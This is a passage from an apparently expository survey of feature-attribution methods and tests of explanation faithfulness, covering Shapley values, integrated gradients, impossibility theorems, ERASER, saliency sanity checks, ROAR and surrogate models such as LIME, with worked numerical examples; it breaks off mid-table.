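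Fixing the baseline doesn't restore uniqueness when inputs can vary continuously, because infinitely many methods then satisfy the four axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi add the requirement that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the scores alone. One more axiom then decides the winner:

- The Shapley value with a baseline is the only method left if raising an input must never lower its score in a model whose output never falls as that input rises.
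- Integrated gradients are the only method left if scores must be proportional to the inputs whenever the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero.

For the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, with a baseline of zero, the output is 216. Integrated gradients attribute 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, a ratio of five to one, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients give $x_1$ all the credit, while the Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who favour integrated gradients, admit that preferring one of these two answers to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

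The first premise is also open to dispute. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models. As Kumar and colleagues describe the proposal, it drops symmetry so that causes can be switched before their effects. Game theorists have called linearity "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and dummy, and Kumar and colleagues question it too. They concede that without linearity, the remaining axioms allow a useless method, which gives zero to inputs that have no effect and divides the total equally among the others. For $100x_1 + x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline zero, this method would give each input 50.5.

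But the Shapley value is just as uninformative for products. If the inputs are independent and average zero in the data, and absent inputs are drawn from the data, every factor of a product gets the same score. At $(10, 0.1)$, for example, the product is 1 and each input gets 0.5.

### Whether axioms can give scores a meaning

Even if everyone accepted the axioms, they would not show that scores mean what people take them to mean. Kumar and colleagues give an example with one input. A model computes $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, and in the data $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. For a person with $x = 1$, the output is 2, and efficiency requires the score to be $2 - 0 = 2$. The output is highest at $x = 1$, so any change to $x$ would lower it. But the person sees a positive score for an above-average input, and may well conclude that a higher value would raise the output further.

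The score meets all the axioms even though the person's conclusion is false, so satisfying the axioms can't guarantee that conclusion. The axioms describe how scores relate to a function and a baseline, not what happens when someone raises the input from its present value. Such misreadings are a practical problem. Kumar and colleagues cite another group's study in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

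*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for models with yes-or-no inputs, Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. The paper counts an input as relevant if the input appears in at least one rule that guarantees the model's output and has no unnecessary conditions.

A smaller mismatch is easy to check by hand. Let a model output 0 only if $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, and 1 otherwise. At $(1,1)$, the rule "$x_1 = 1$" guarantees the output, while $x_2 = 1$ neither guarantees it alone nor adds anything to the rule. But if absent inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the Shapley values are 0.375 and −0.125. The second value is negative because, when $x_1$ is unknown, learning that $x_2 = 1$ lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5. Both scores are correct as averages, so the title's "refutation" applies only to reading them as measures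 of whether an input helps guarantee the output.

The axioms do give scores some meaning. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the efficiency axiom gives a score's size and sign their meaning, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that it lets people read each score as a contribution to part of the change in output. This reading is literally true when there is one input, but with several inputs efficiency fixes only the total of the scores. Nothing in the function $x_1 x_2$ makes it a fact that $x_1$ produced half of the product. The equal split comes from the rule that interchangeable inputs get equal shares.

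Sometimes people want a rule of division. Both methods have counterparts in economics, where several parties share the cost of a joint project and the axioms express what they regard as a reasonable division. If someone wants to divide an insurance premium among the facts that determined it, and accepts a method's axioms, then uniqueness is a good argument for that method, because no other satisfies them. But uniqueness does not show whether the premium would fall if one of the facts changed.

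### Inferring behaviour at changed inputs

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this weakness into a general theorem. It concerns someone who knows only the scores and wants to infer how the output behaves when one input $x_j$ moves within a range of $\pm\delta$ around its present value. The person might want to know whether the output rises or falls. The theorem makes three assumptions:

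- The method is efficient and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP qualify under the usual conditions.
- The input can take values beyond the range, and some of the baseline lies out there. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside the range is enough.
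- The model could be any member of a rich class, which includes functions that show either behaviour inside the range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class.

You can see why the result holds from a model with a single input. Efficiency requires the score to equal $f(x) - f(x')$, or $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline examples if the baseline is a collection. Let the baseline $x'$ be 0, the present value $x$ be 1, and the range of interest be 0.8 to 1.2. The models below are linear between the listed points.

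| Model near $x = 1$ | Output at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| falling | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| rising, different baseline output | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |

The first three models have the same score but behave in three different ways around $x = 1$. The last behaves exactly like the first in that range but scores zero. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models always exist under their assumptions. For any behaviour inside the range and any score, they adjust the function's slope outside the range until the baseline output produces that score. With several inputs, they sum one such function per input, and linearity keeps the scores separate.

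Now take any rule for guessing "rising" or "falling" from the scores, including rules that toss a coin. Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be the probability that the rule is right about the rising model for which it does worst, and define $p_{\text{fall}}$ in the same way. A rising and a falling model with identical scores must get the same guess, so

$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \le 1$$

Tossing a fair coin instead of using the scores gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the scores guarantees a better result.

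This guarantee covers only worst cases, so scores could still be useful for the networks people train, where they might work better than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived models. One is a proof that, in a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope more than a quarter of the time under mild conditions.

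They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, then used attribution scores to guess whether raising an input was better than lowering it and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model around the input) and one other local method did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images.

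The scores in the table above are still correct. In the first three models, the output at 1 is 1 higher than at 0. The theorem rules out a particular inference from that fact, but attribution methods can still answer narrower questions. If the input changes to the baseline value and everything else stays the same, the deletion score gives the exact difference in output. If the change is small enough, the gradient gives a good approximation of the difference and distinguishes the rising, falling and flat models.

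How small is small enough depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient alone. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the output at $x$. They compare all candidate models that give this output with those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if, on a large enough random sample of inputs, the second group can produce fewer patterns of outputs than the first.

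If the candidates include every differentiable function, a gradient is uninformative, because one can bend any candidate in a tiny region around $x$ to give it the required slope without changing its output at any of the sampled points. The gradient becomes informative if we know limits on how steep the function can be and how fast its slope can change, because it then constrains the function near $x$.

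The same pattern holds for SHAP and decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions. SHAP is uninformative if the trees can have any depth and informative if their depth is limited. It can be uninformative even for models that add up one function per input feature. For these models, SHAP scores recover exactly how far each function's value lies above or below its average, which is about as good as an attribution can get, but they are still uninformative if each function can be an arbitrarily deep tree. A score can therefore be perfectly accurate about the input it explains without implying anything about how the model treats other inputs.

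The reliable alternative is to run the model on the changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when ten pixels of an X-ray might contain a watermark. They assume a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and ask whether a 5 percent change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect with a probability above 90 percent and never raise a false alarm. An efficient and linear method would still be unreliable under the same assumption about steepness. The runs take a lot of computation for one question, but they give direct evidence about the model's behaviour.

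### Correlated inputs and equally good models

A second impossibility result concerns rankings. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. They use these words in a special sense. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the model's scores do. It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could have produced. It is complete if it ranks every pair without ties, which has nothing to do with efficiency, although some papers call efficiency completeness. (Caraker and colleagues also describe Bilodeau's theorem as proof that efficiency and linearity cannot coexist. They can, and the theorem is about methods that have both.)

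To prove this, suppose that two good models score inputs $j$ and $k$ in opposite orders. A complete ranking must place one input above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is also stable, it places $j$ above $k$ for both models. But one of the models scores $k$ higher, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

When inputs are correlated, it is plausible that training could produce models whose attribution scores rank the same inputs in opposite orders. If an applicant's income appears twice in the data, as $x_1$ and $x_2$, then the models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ make the same prediction for every applicant, and training might produce either. At $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and 0 under the first model and 0 and 2 under the second. Caraker and colleagues argue that ordinary training with random elements will produce both orders when inputs are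 interchangeable. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68 percent.

The theorem is therefore about a set of equally good models. For one fixed model there is no conflict, because its own scores rank the inputs faithfully and, barring ties, completely. "The first model relies on $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$" is true no matter how many other models rely on $x_2$. But it doesn't support a conclusion about the training procedure or the world, such as "income matters more than the copy for predicting default".

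Caraker and colleagues propose averaging attribution scores over many models trained with different random seeds. In synthetic data, retraining a single model reversed the order of two correlated inputs in 16 to 19 percent of comparisons. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to between 3 and 4 percent. Averaging also makes the ranking of unrelated inputs more reliable, because each average varies less as models are added. Some pairs need far more than 25 models. For example, the order of two closely related measurements in a breast cancer dataset still flipped in about 30 percent of comparisons when scores were averaged over 25 models.

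Averaging scores over models gives up completeness, because two interchangeable inputs have the same expected score and should be reported as tied. Their averages over a finite number of models will rarely be exactly equal, so someone has to decide when a difference is too small to count. Caraker and colleagues use a statistical test for this.

Averaging also discards the order of the inputs in any particular model, which for five interchangeable inputs could be any of 120. Caraker and colleagues reply that this information is unreliable, because retraining would change it. That is a good reply to someone who wants to know what the data support, but a poor one to an applicant whom the model $2x_1$ has turned down. Averaging the two income models gives each input a score of 1, but changing $x_2$ alone would not change this applicant's result. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues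 themselves recommend reporting that model's own scores next to the average, with a warning that they are unstable.

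## Tests of whether attributions are faithful, and why they disagree

An attribution score is computed from a formula, so checking the arithmetic can't show whether the score describes the model the way readers assume. To test this, researchers change the input or the model and check whether the result is what they would expect if the attribution were faithful. Many such tests exist, and the same attribution often passes some and fails others.

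### Predicting the effect of a change

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a prediction. Let $I$ be a change that someone subtracts from the input $x$, drawn at random from a distribution $\mu$. Read as effects per unit of each input, the scores $\phi$ predict that the output will fall by $I^\top \phi$, which is each score times the change in its input, added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

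$$\text{INFD}(\phi; f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower values are better. The measure is a special case of the average error $L_\mu(e)$ from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, where the questions have the form "how far does the output fall after this change?"

For the planet prompt, a line counts as 1 if present and 0 if deleted. The table compares two attributions, deletion scores and Shapley values, for the professor's line and the Venus line.

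| Deleted | Actual fall in the frequency of B | Fall predicted by deletion scores | Fall predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| professor's line | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.515 |
| Venus line | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.265 |
| both | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

If $\mu$ contains only the two single deletions, the infidelity is 0 for the deletion scores and 0.0072 for the Shapley values. If it contains only the joint deletion, the infidelity is 0.0289 for the deletion scores and 0 for the Shapley values. If all three changes are equally likely, the Shapley values do better, because the infidelity is 0.0096 for the deletion scores and 0.0048 for the Shapley values.

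Yeh and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The gradient has the lowest infidelity for vanishingly small changes to one input at a time, and the deletion score has the lowest when single inputs are set to zero. Any attribution that satisfies efficiency is optimal if the only change is from the whole input to the baseline. The Shapley value is optimal for a particular weighting of sets of inputs. Yeh and colleagues see this as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones. It also means that we can't use infidelity to choose between these methods until we decide which changes matter.

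Yeh and colleagues also measure sensitivity, the largest change in the scores when the input is altered slightly. People may reasonably distrust an explanation that changes a lot after a tiny change to the input. But low sensitivity alone is not evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that gives the same scores for every input has the lowest possible sensitivity.

### Deleting or keeping the selected words

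Many explanations of text only select some words, called a rationale, without giving them scores. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for such explanations, proposes two measures. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text $x$, let $x^{\setminus R}$ be the text without the rationale $R$, and let $x^R$ be the rationale alone. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = m(x) - m(x^{\setminus R})$$

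$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = m(x) - m(x^R)$$

To test an attribution, a researcher takes its highest-scoring words as the rationale. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence drops when those words are deleted, and sufficiency is how much it drops when only those words are kept. If the model relied on those words, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. *ERASER* uses as many words as people selected on average in the same dataset, or averages the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent.

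On film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness, gradients 0.142, attention weights (which measure how strongly attention layers draw on each token) 0.129, and random scores 0.058. The three methods ranked in the reverse order for agreement with the words that people had marked. If comprehensiveness is a good measure of faithfulness, this supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that agreement with people measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. *ERASER* doesn't present either measure as the best available.

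The two measures can conflict even when nothing about the model is unknown. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.05 probability of being negative, plus 0.50 if it contains "dreadful" or "awful" or both, plus 0.40 if it contains "slow". For a review with all three words the probability is 0.95. Compare two one-word rationales:

| Rationale | Probability without the word | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only the word | Sufficiency |
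|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dreadful" | 0.95 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| "slow" | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

"Dreadful" is the better explanation by sufficiency because it contributes more on its own. "Slow" is better by comprehensiveness because if "dreadful" is removed, "awful" can replace it.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict in this way. Their model has four inputs, each present or absent, and adding an input never lowers the output. The output is 20 with all four inputs, and deleting one lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which is deleted. With only two inputs present, the output is 1 for the first and second, 7 for the second and third, 6 for the third and fourth, and 5 for the first and fourth. They compare three attributions,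 taking the two highest-scoring inputs of each as the rationale and measuring infidelity over single deletions.

| Scores of the four inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first on one of the three measures. The first attribution gives the exact effect of deleting each input on its own, but it ranks last on the other two measures because those effects are of little use for predicting what happens when two inputs are deleted together.

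### Randomising the model's weights

Two early tests changed the model, either along with the input or instead of it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied attributions for image classifiers, which researchers display as pictures with the important pixels highlighted. They noticed that some of these pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. Such a picture can be convincing because it outlines a bird in a photograph, regardless of what the model has learned about birds.

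The first test replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down to the input or in one layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights. An attribution that depends on what the network learned should then change. The second test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95 percent of the shuffled labels. This network can't predict the labels of new images better than chance, so its attributions should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

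Gradients and GradCAM, a method based on gradients at a late layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its pictures stayed the same however much of the network was random. The result for integrated gradients depended on how one compared the pictures. The outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores changed, and the rank correlation with the original signed scores dropped to zero almost at once.

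Later work weakened the conclusions drawn from these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation on tasks built so that each image contained several objects, only one of which was relevant to the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks, as plain gradients did, so its failure on the original tasks had depended partly on the images.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the randomisation test with one that covers image regions with blurred patches in order of importance. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed gradients and integrated gradients when regions were covered, but did worse than both under randomisation. They give two reasons for the discrepancy.

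One problem is that noise helps a method pass the test. The test compares a method's pictures before and after randomisation, and the method does better the less similar they are. Two pictures of unrelated random dots are about as dissimilar as the measure allows. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage.

The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the model as it was. The network can be written as $g(h(x))$, where $h$ is the lower layers and $g$ the upper ones. If $h$ doesn't respond to a patch of lake in the background, then $g(h(x))$ doesn't either, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful attribution must therefore give the lake a score of zero both before and after $g$ is randomised. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so their outputs remain correlated with the original ones after a layer is randomised. Changing completely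 in such a case would make an attribution less faithful.

Binder and colleagues agree that attributions should depend on the model's weights. If an attribution is the same for a trained network and a fully random one, on a task where the two networks work differently, it can't explain what the trained network learned. But how much an attribution changes is a poor basis for ranking methods that do respond to the weights, and passing the test shows very little, since random dots also pass it.

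### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, started from a problem with deletion tests. If a classifier fails on a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out, the pixels may have been informative, or the classifier may simply never have met such a picture. Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", gives the model a chance to get used to such pictures:

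1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, for example the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the changed training images, five times over, to average out chance differences.
4. Measure its accuracy on the changed test images. The better the attribution, the further accuracy should fall.

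The baseline is a random ranking of pixels. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network had an accuracy of 76.68 percent. Replacing a randomly chosen 90 percent of the pixels cut this to 0.5 percent without retraining, but a retrained network still reached 63.53 percent. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the altered images being unlike those the network was trained on, not from lost information.

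Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking, on three datasets and at every level of removal. Two other methods did far better than random. Both combine many noisy copies of an attribution, one by averaging the squared scores and the other by taking their variance. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, but this hardly distinguished the methods.

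A flaw in the test may partly explain the surprising result that three standard methods did worse than guessing. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that the retrained network can learn to identify the class from the pattern of gaps left by the removed pixels. If an attribution puts the gaps at the top for cats and at the bottom for dogs, the network can tell cats from dogs without any of the removed pixels. Accuracy then stays high, which makes the attribution look bad. Random gaps contain no such clue, so the random ranking has an advantage. One revision, ROAD, fills the gaps with noisy blends of neighbouring pixels so that the pattern is hard to detect. Another, Eval-X, trains a single network on images with half their pixels removed at random.

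A second objection applies even without this leak. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that the retrained network is a different model, so conclusions about it might not hold for the original. Hooker and colleagues had raised this objection themselves and replied that if removing some pixels lowers accuracy, those pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. This reply is less convincing when accuracy does not fall. Take the model $2x_1$ from the previous section, where $x_2$ is an exact copy of the applicant's income $x_1$. The correct attribution is "2 and 0". But after $x_1$ is removed, the retrained model uses $x_2$ and stays just as accurate, so this attribution does no better than a random one. Hooker and colleagues suggest looking for a sharp fall in accuracy once every copy has been removed, which reveals the redundancy but not which copy the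 original model used.

Their own demonstration on artificial data has a similar ambiguity. It has 16 inputs, and input number $i$ is

$$x_i = d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,(a_i z + \epsilon_i)$$

The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, while $\eta$ and $\epsilon_i$ are noise. Only the first four weights $a_i$ are nonzero, so the other twelve inputs carry no information about the label. Hooker and colleagues tested a ranking that puts these twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they were removed, which made a terrible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all twelve had been removed. But the twelve inputs share the noise $\eta$ with the informative four, so a linear model gives them weight to cancel that noise, like the suppressor variable in Haufe and colleagues' example. The early fall in accuracy therefore partly reflects the original model's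 use of these inputs.

ROAR is therefore better suited to testing claims about which inputs carry information about the label than claims about how one trained model uses them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, although retraining takes so much compute that researchers have used ROAR only on a small scale.

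### Inputs the model never met in training

Text has the same problem as photographs. Deleting the Jupiter line from the planet prompt leaves options A, C and D below a hint that the answer is B. If the model then answers B less often, the cause may be the loss of the word "Jupiter" or the gap in the list. In one of *ERASER*'s experiments, on reports of medical trials, a model was on average more confident in its prediction when given only the words selected by gradients than when given the whole text. This suggests that confidence doesn't simply reflect the amount of evidence.

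The strangeness of the shortened prompt matters for some claims but not others. "Without the Jupiter line, the model answers B in 30 of 100 runs" is true however strange the prompt is. But the strangeness is a problem for the conclusion that the line's content contributed 40 percentage points in the original prompt.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, respond by changing how the model is trained. They define faithfulness relative to a set of allowed interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, and require two things:

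- **Agreement.** The attribution predicts the effect of each intervention. If $\Delta$ is the observed change in the model's score for an output and $\hat\Delta$ is the change that the attribution implies, then $|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$.
- **Validity.** The interventions produce inputs or internal states of a kind that the model met in training.

On this definition, gradients of an ordinary model fail agreement, because a tiny change may not have the same effect as removing a word. Deletion tests usually fail validity.

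To meet the second condition, Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to recover hidden tokens. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, from a few to nearly all, with a special mask token, so inputs with masked words are common in its training. They compute input scores with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. The model also has a layer that represents its state as a sum of concepts and a remainder. The score of each possible output token is the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder, so attributions to concepts are exact at that point in the computation. Steerling-8B scores within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

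This addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but apart from the loss in performance, its drawback is that it can't be applied to a model already trained in the ordinary way. Nor does it fully solve the problem for Steerling-8B itself. Integrated gradients evaluates the model at blends of a word and the mask, whereas training uses only one or the other. If only one word changes, the blends do no harm, because the slopes add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two familiar endpoints, but if all words change together, each word's share depends on the model's behaviour at blends that were not in its training.

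Masking a word measures what the word adds to its context. A model that has learned to guess hidden words may guess "professor" from "A Stanford [hidden] thinks the answer is B", and then its output will hardly change. The low score would be correct as a measure of what the word adds, but finding out what happens when the sentence has no professor in it requires a different comparison. The definition is also relative to a set of interventions, so an attribution can match the effects of masking one word at a time and still be far off for masking two, like the deletion scores in the planet example.

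### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues write many of these tests in one common form, which they call the faithfulness functional. It has three parts:

- the comparisons $\nu$, a rule for choosing the changed inputs $x'$;
- the assessment $\ell$, a rule for how well the model's response to one such change fits the explanation;
- the aggregation $\mathcal{A}$, which combines the assessments into one number.

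For an explanation $e$ of the output at $x$, and a score $s$ that measures the model's support for that output, the faithfulness is

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

where each $\omega$ is one comparison. The assessment may use the model only through $s(x)$ and $s(x')$, and the choice of comparisons may not involve further runs of the model. Without such limits, someone could hide the whole test in one of the three parts. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this form and show that each version ranks every pair of explanations exactly as the original does.

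| Criterion | Changed input | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random change to the input | the output changes by the predicted amount | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of inputs at baseline | larger falls go with larger summed scores | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | rationale deleted | the output falls | one comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | more and more top-ranked regions replaced | the output falls early | mean |
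| Prediction gap on important features | noise added to top-ranked inputs | the output moves, up or down | mean |
| Sufficiency | rationale alone | the output stays high | one comparison |
| Insertion | blurred image with top-ranked pixels restored | the output rises early | mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | noise added to all other inputs | the output stays the same | mean |

The first two criteria test whether the scores match the changes in output. The next three test whether the output depends on the selected inputs, and the last three test whether those inputs are enough to produce it.

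Small differences between the measures in the table can reverse the verdict on an explanation. Suppose an explanation of the answer B selects only the Venus line. Deleting that line raises the frequency of B from 0.70 to 0.88, so comprehensiveness is −0.18, which counts against the explanation. Under the prediction gap on important features, which uses only the size of the change, the same 0.18 counts in its favour. Comprehensiveness suits the claim that the line supported the answer, while the prediction gap suits the claim that the line made a difference.

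Tests that alter the model, such as ROAR and randomising the weights, don't fit the form, and Shanklin and colleagues exclude them.

### One incomplete requirement, or something else

Why do the criteria disagree? Shanklin and colleagues argue that they are different ways of completing one requirement that is incomplete as it stands. The argument runs as follows:

1. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy: a faithful explanation is accurate about the model's behaviour.
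2. Accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim.
3. Attributions and rationales do not fix their own claim. A rationale can mean that the output depends on the selected words or that these words are enough for it. A list of scores can be a prediction of changes, a ranking, or a way to select the top few inputs.
4. The general requirement to be accurate does not supply the missing claim.
5. So the requirement is incomplete, and the purpose and use of the explanation have to complete it.

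The table of criteria separately supports the conclusion. If the argument is right, the criteria should differ in what they take the explanation to claim, which changed inputs the claim covers, and how strictly it must hold. The three parts of the functional show these differences.

The third premise is the most open to challenge. A score published with its formula and baseline does have a definite claim, that the formula gives this number, but testing that claim only checks the arithmetic. Deletion scores, for example, have zero infidelity for single deletions by definition, so we learn nothing about them from that result. A test becomes informative when people use a score to support a claim that goes beyond its formula, such as an inference from single deletions to joint ones. The formula doesn't determine which further claim that is, so the premise holds for the uses that make testing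 worthwhile.

Imperfect measurement of a single true quantity, faithfulness, can't fully explain why comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree. If it did, better measurement would make them agree, but in the example with "dreadful" and "slow", both values are exact and the two rankings still differ. Shanklin and colleagues make the same point about all eight criteria, since each version in the common form reproduces the original exactly, so the differences lie in the quantities themselves. They also cite a study by another group that applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for image attributions and found that the measures did not assess the same notion of fidelity.

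Still, some disagreement does come from bad measurement. An accuracy of 0.5 percent without retraining is a badly misleading measure of how much information 90 percent of the pixels carry, and the 63.53 percent accuracy with retraining is a much better one. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement for a removed input can be a matter of measurement in one setting and part of the claim in another.

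The other rival explanation is that the researchers have different concepts of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues object that all eight criteria judge an explanation by the same kind of fact, the model's outputs on the original and changed inputs. That is true, but the rules of the functional exclude any criterion that uses anything else, so the agreement among the eight can't show that the wider field shares one concept. For instance, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory faithfulness requires matching steps, which outputs can't establish because two programs with different steps can give the same output for every input. Shanklin and colleagues name a dispute of this kind as an example of what rival concepts would look like, and they limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models.

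Within that limit, their account fits the evidence best. If two conflicting tests are both exact, looking for the more accurate one is pointless. A researcher can report both numbers, each with the claim it tests, and treat "dreadful" and "slow" as good explanations of different things. Someone who has to choose one needs a reason from outside the model, such as the legal rules on how a lender must state its main reasons for refusing a loan.

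## Simpler models as summaries of a complex one

A list of attribution scores does not specify what it predicts about the model. A surrogate model is more definite, because it gives an output for every input it covers, and anyone can check whether the complex model gives the same one. But people usually read a surrogate to learn why the complex model gives its outputs, and two models can give the same outputs for different reasons.

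### Fitting a tree to a network

A global surrogate covers every input the model might receive. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built such surrogates with an algorithm called TREPAN. It turns a trained neural network into a decision tree with at most 15 questions:

1. Run the network on its training examples and label each one with the network's output, whether or not that output is right.
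2. Find the question that best separates the labels, such as "are at least two of these three symptoms present?"
3. On each branch, invent further inputs that would get that far and label them with the network too, so that every question rests on at least 1,000 examples.
4. Extend the branch with the most to gain. This is the one with the highest product of two numbers: the share of inputs that reach it, and the share of those on which tree and network disagree.

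On four tasks, one of them the diagnosis of heart disease, the trees' fidelity to the network was between 85.7 and 95.9 percent on the test examples. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, give a general formula for fidelity. If $f$ is the model, $g$ the surrogate, $p$ the distribution of inputs and $\ell$ a measure of how much two outputs differ, then

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\ell(g(x), f(x))\big]$$

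If $\ell$ is 1 when the outputs differ and 0 when they match, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models agree. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a faithful surrogate of an inaccurate model has to repeat that model's mistakes.

Higher fidelity often requires a longer surrogate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write surrogates for 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. It worked only from the models' predictions. Its surrogates reproduced 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9 percent for a human analyst's. But they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, and Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not take in a description that long at a glance.

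### Fitting a model near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a local surrogate, which only has to match the model near the input being explained. Their method, LIME, creates many altered versions $z$ of the input $x$, for example by deleting random words, and runs the model on each. It then picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

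Here $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of the input remain. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows, and the width $\sigma$ sets how fast. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the surrogate simple, for instance by letting only a few words affect its output.

The planet prompt shows what the weights do. We consider only the professor's line and the Venus line, use the number of deleted lines as the distance, and choose $\sigma$ so that one deletion halves the weight. Two deletions then cut it to a sixteenth. The best linear surrogate is $0.320 + 0.576\,z'_1 - 0.204\,z'_2$, where $z'_1$ represents the professor's line and $z'_2$ the Venus line.

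| Prompt | Weight | Model's frequency of B | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| both lines | 1 | 0.70 | 0.692 |
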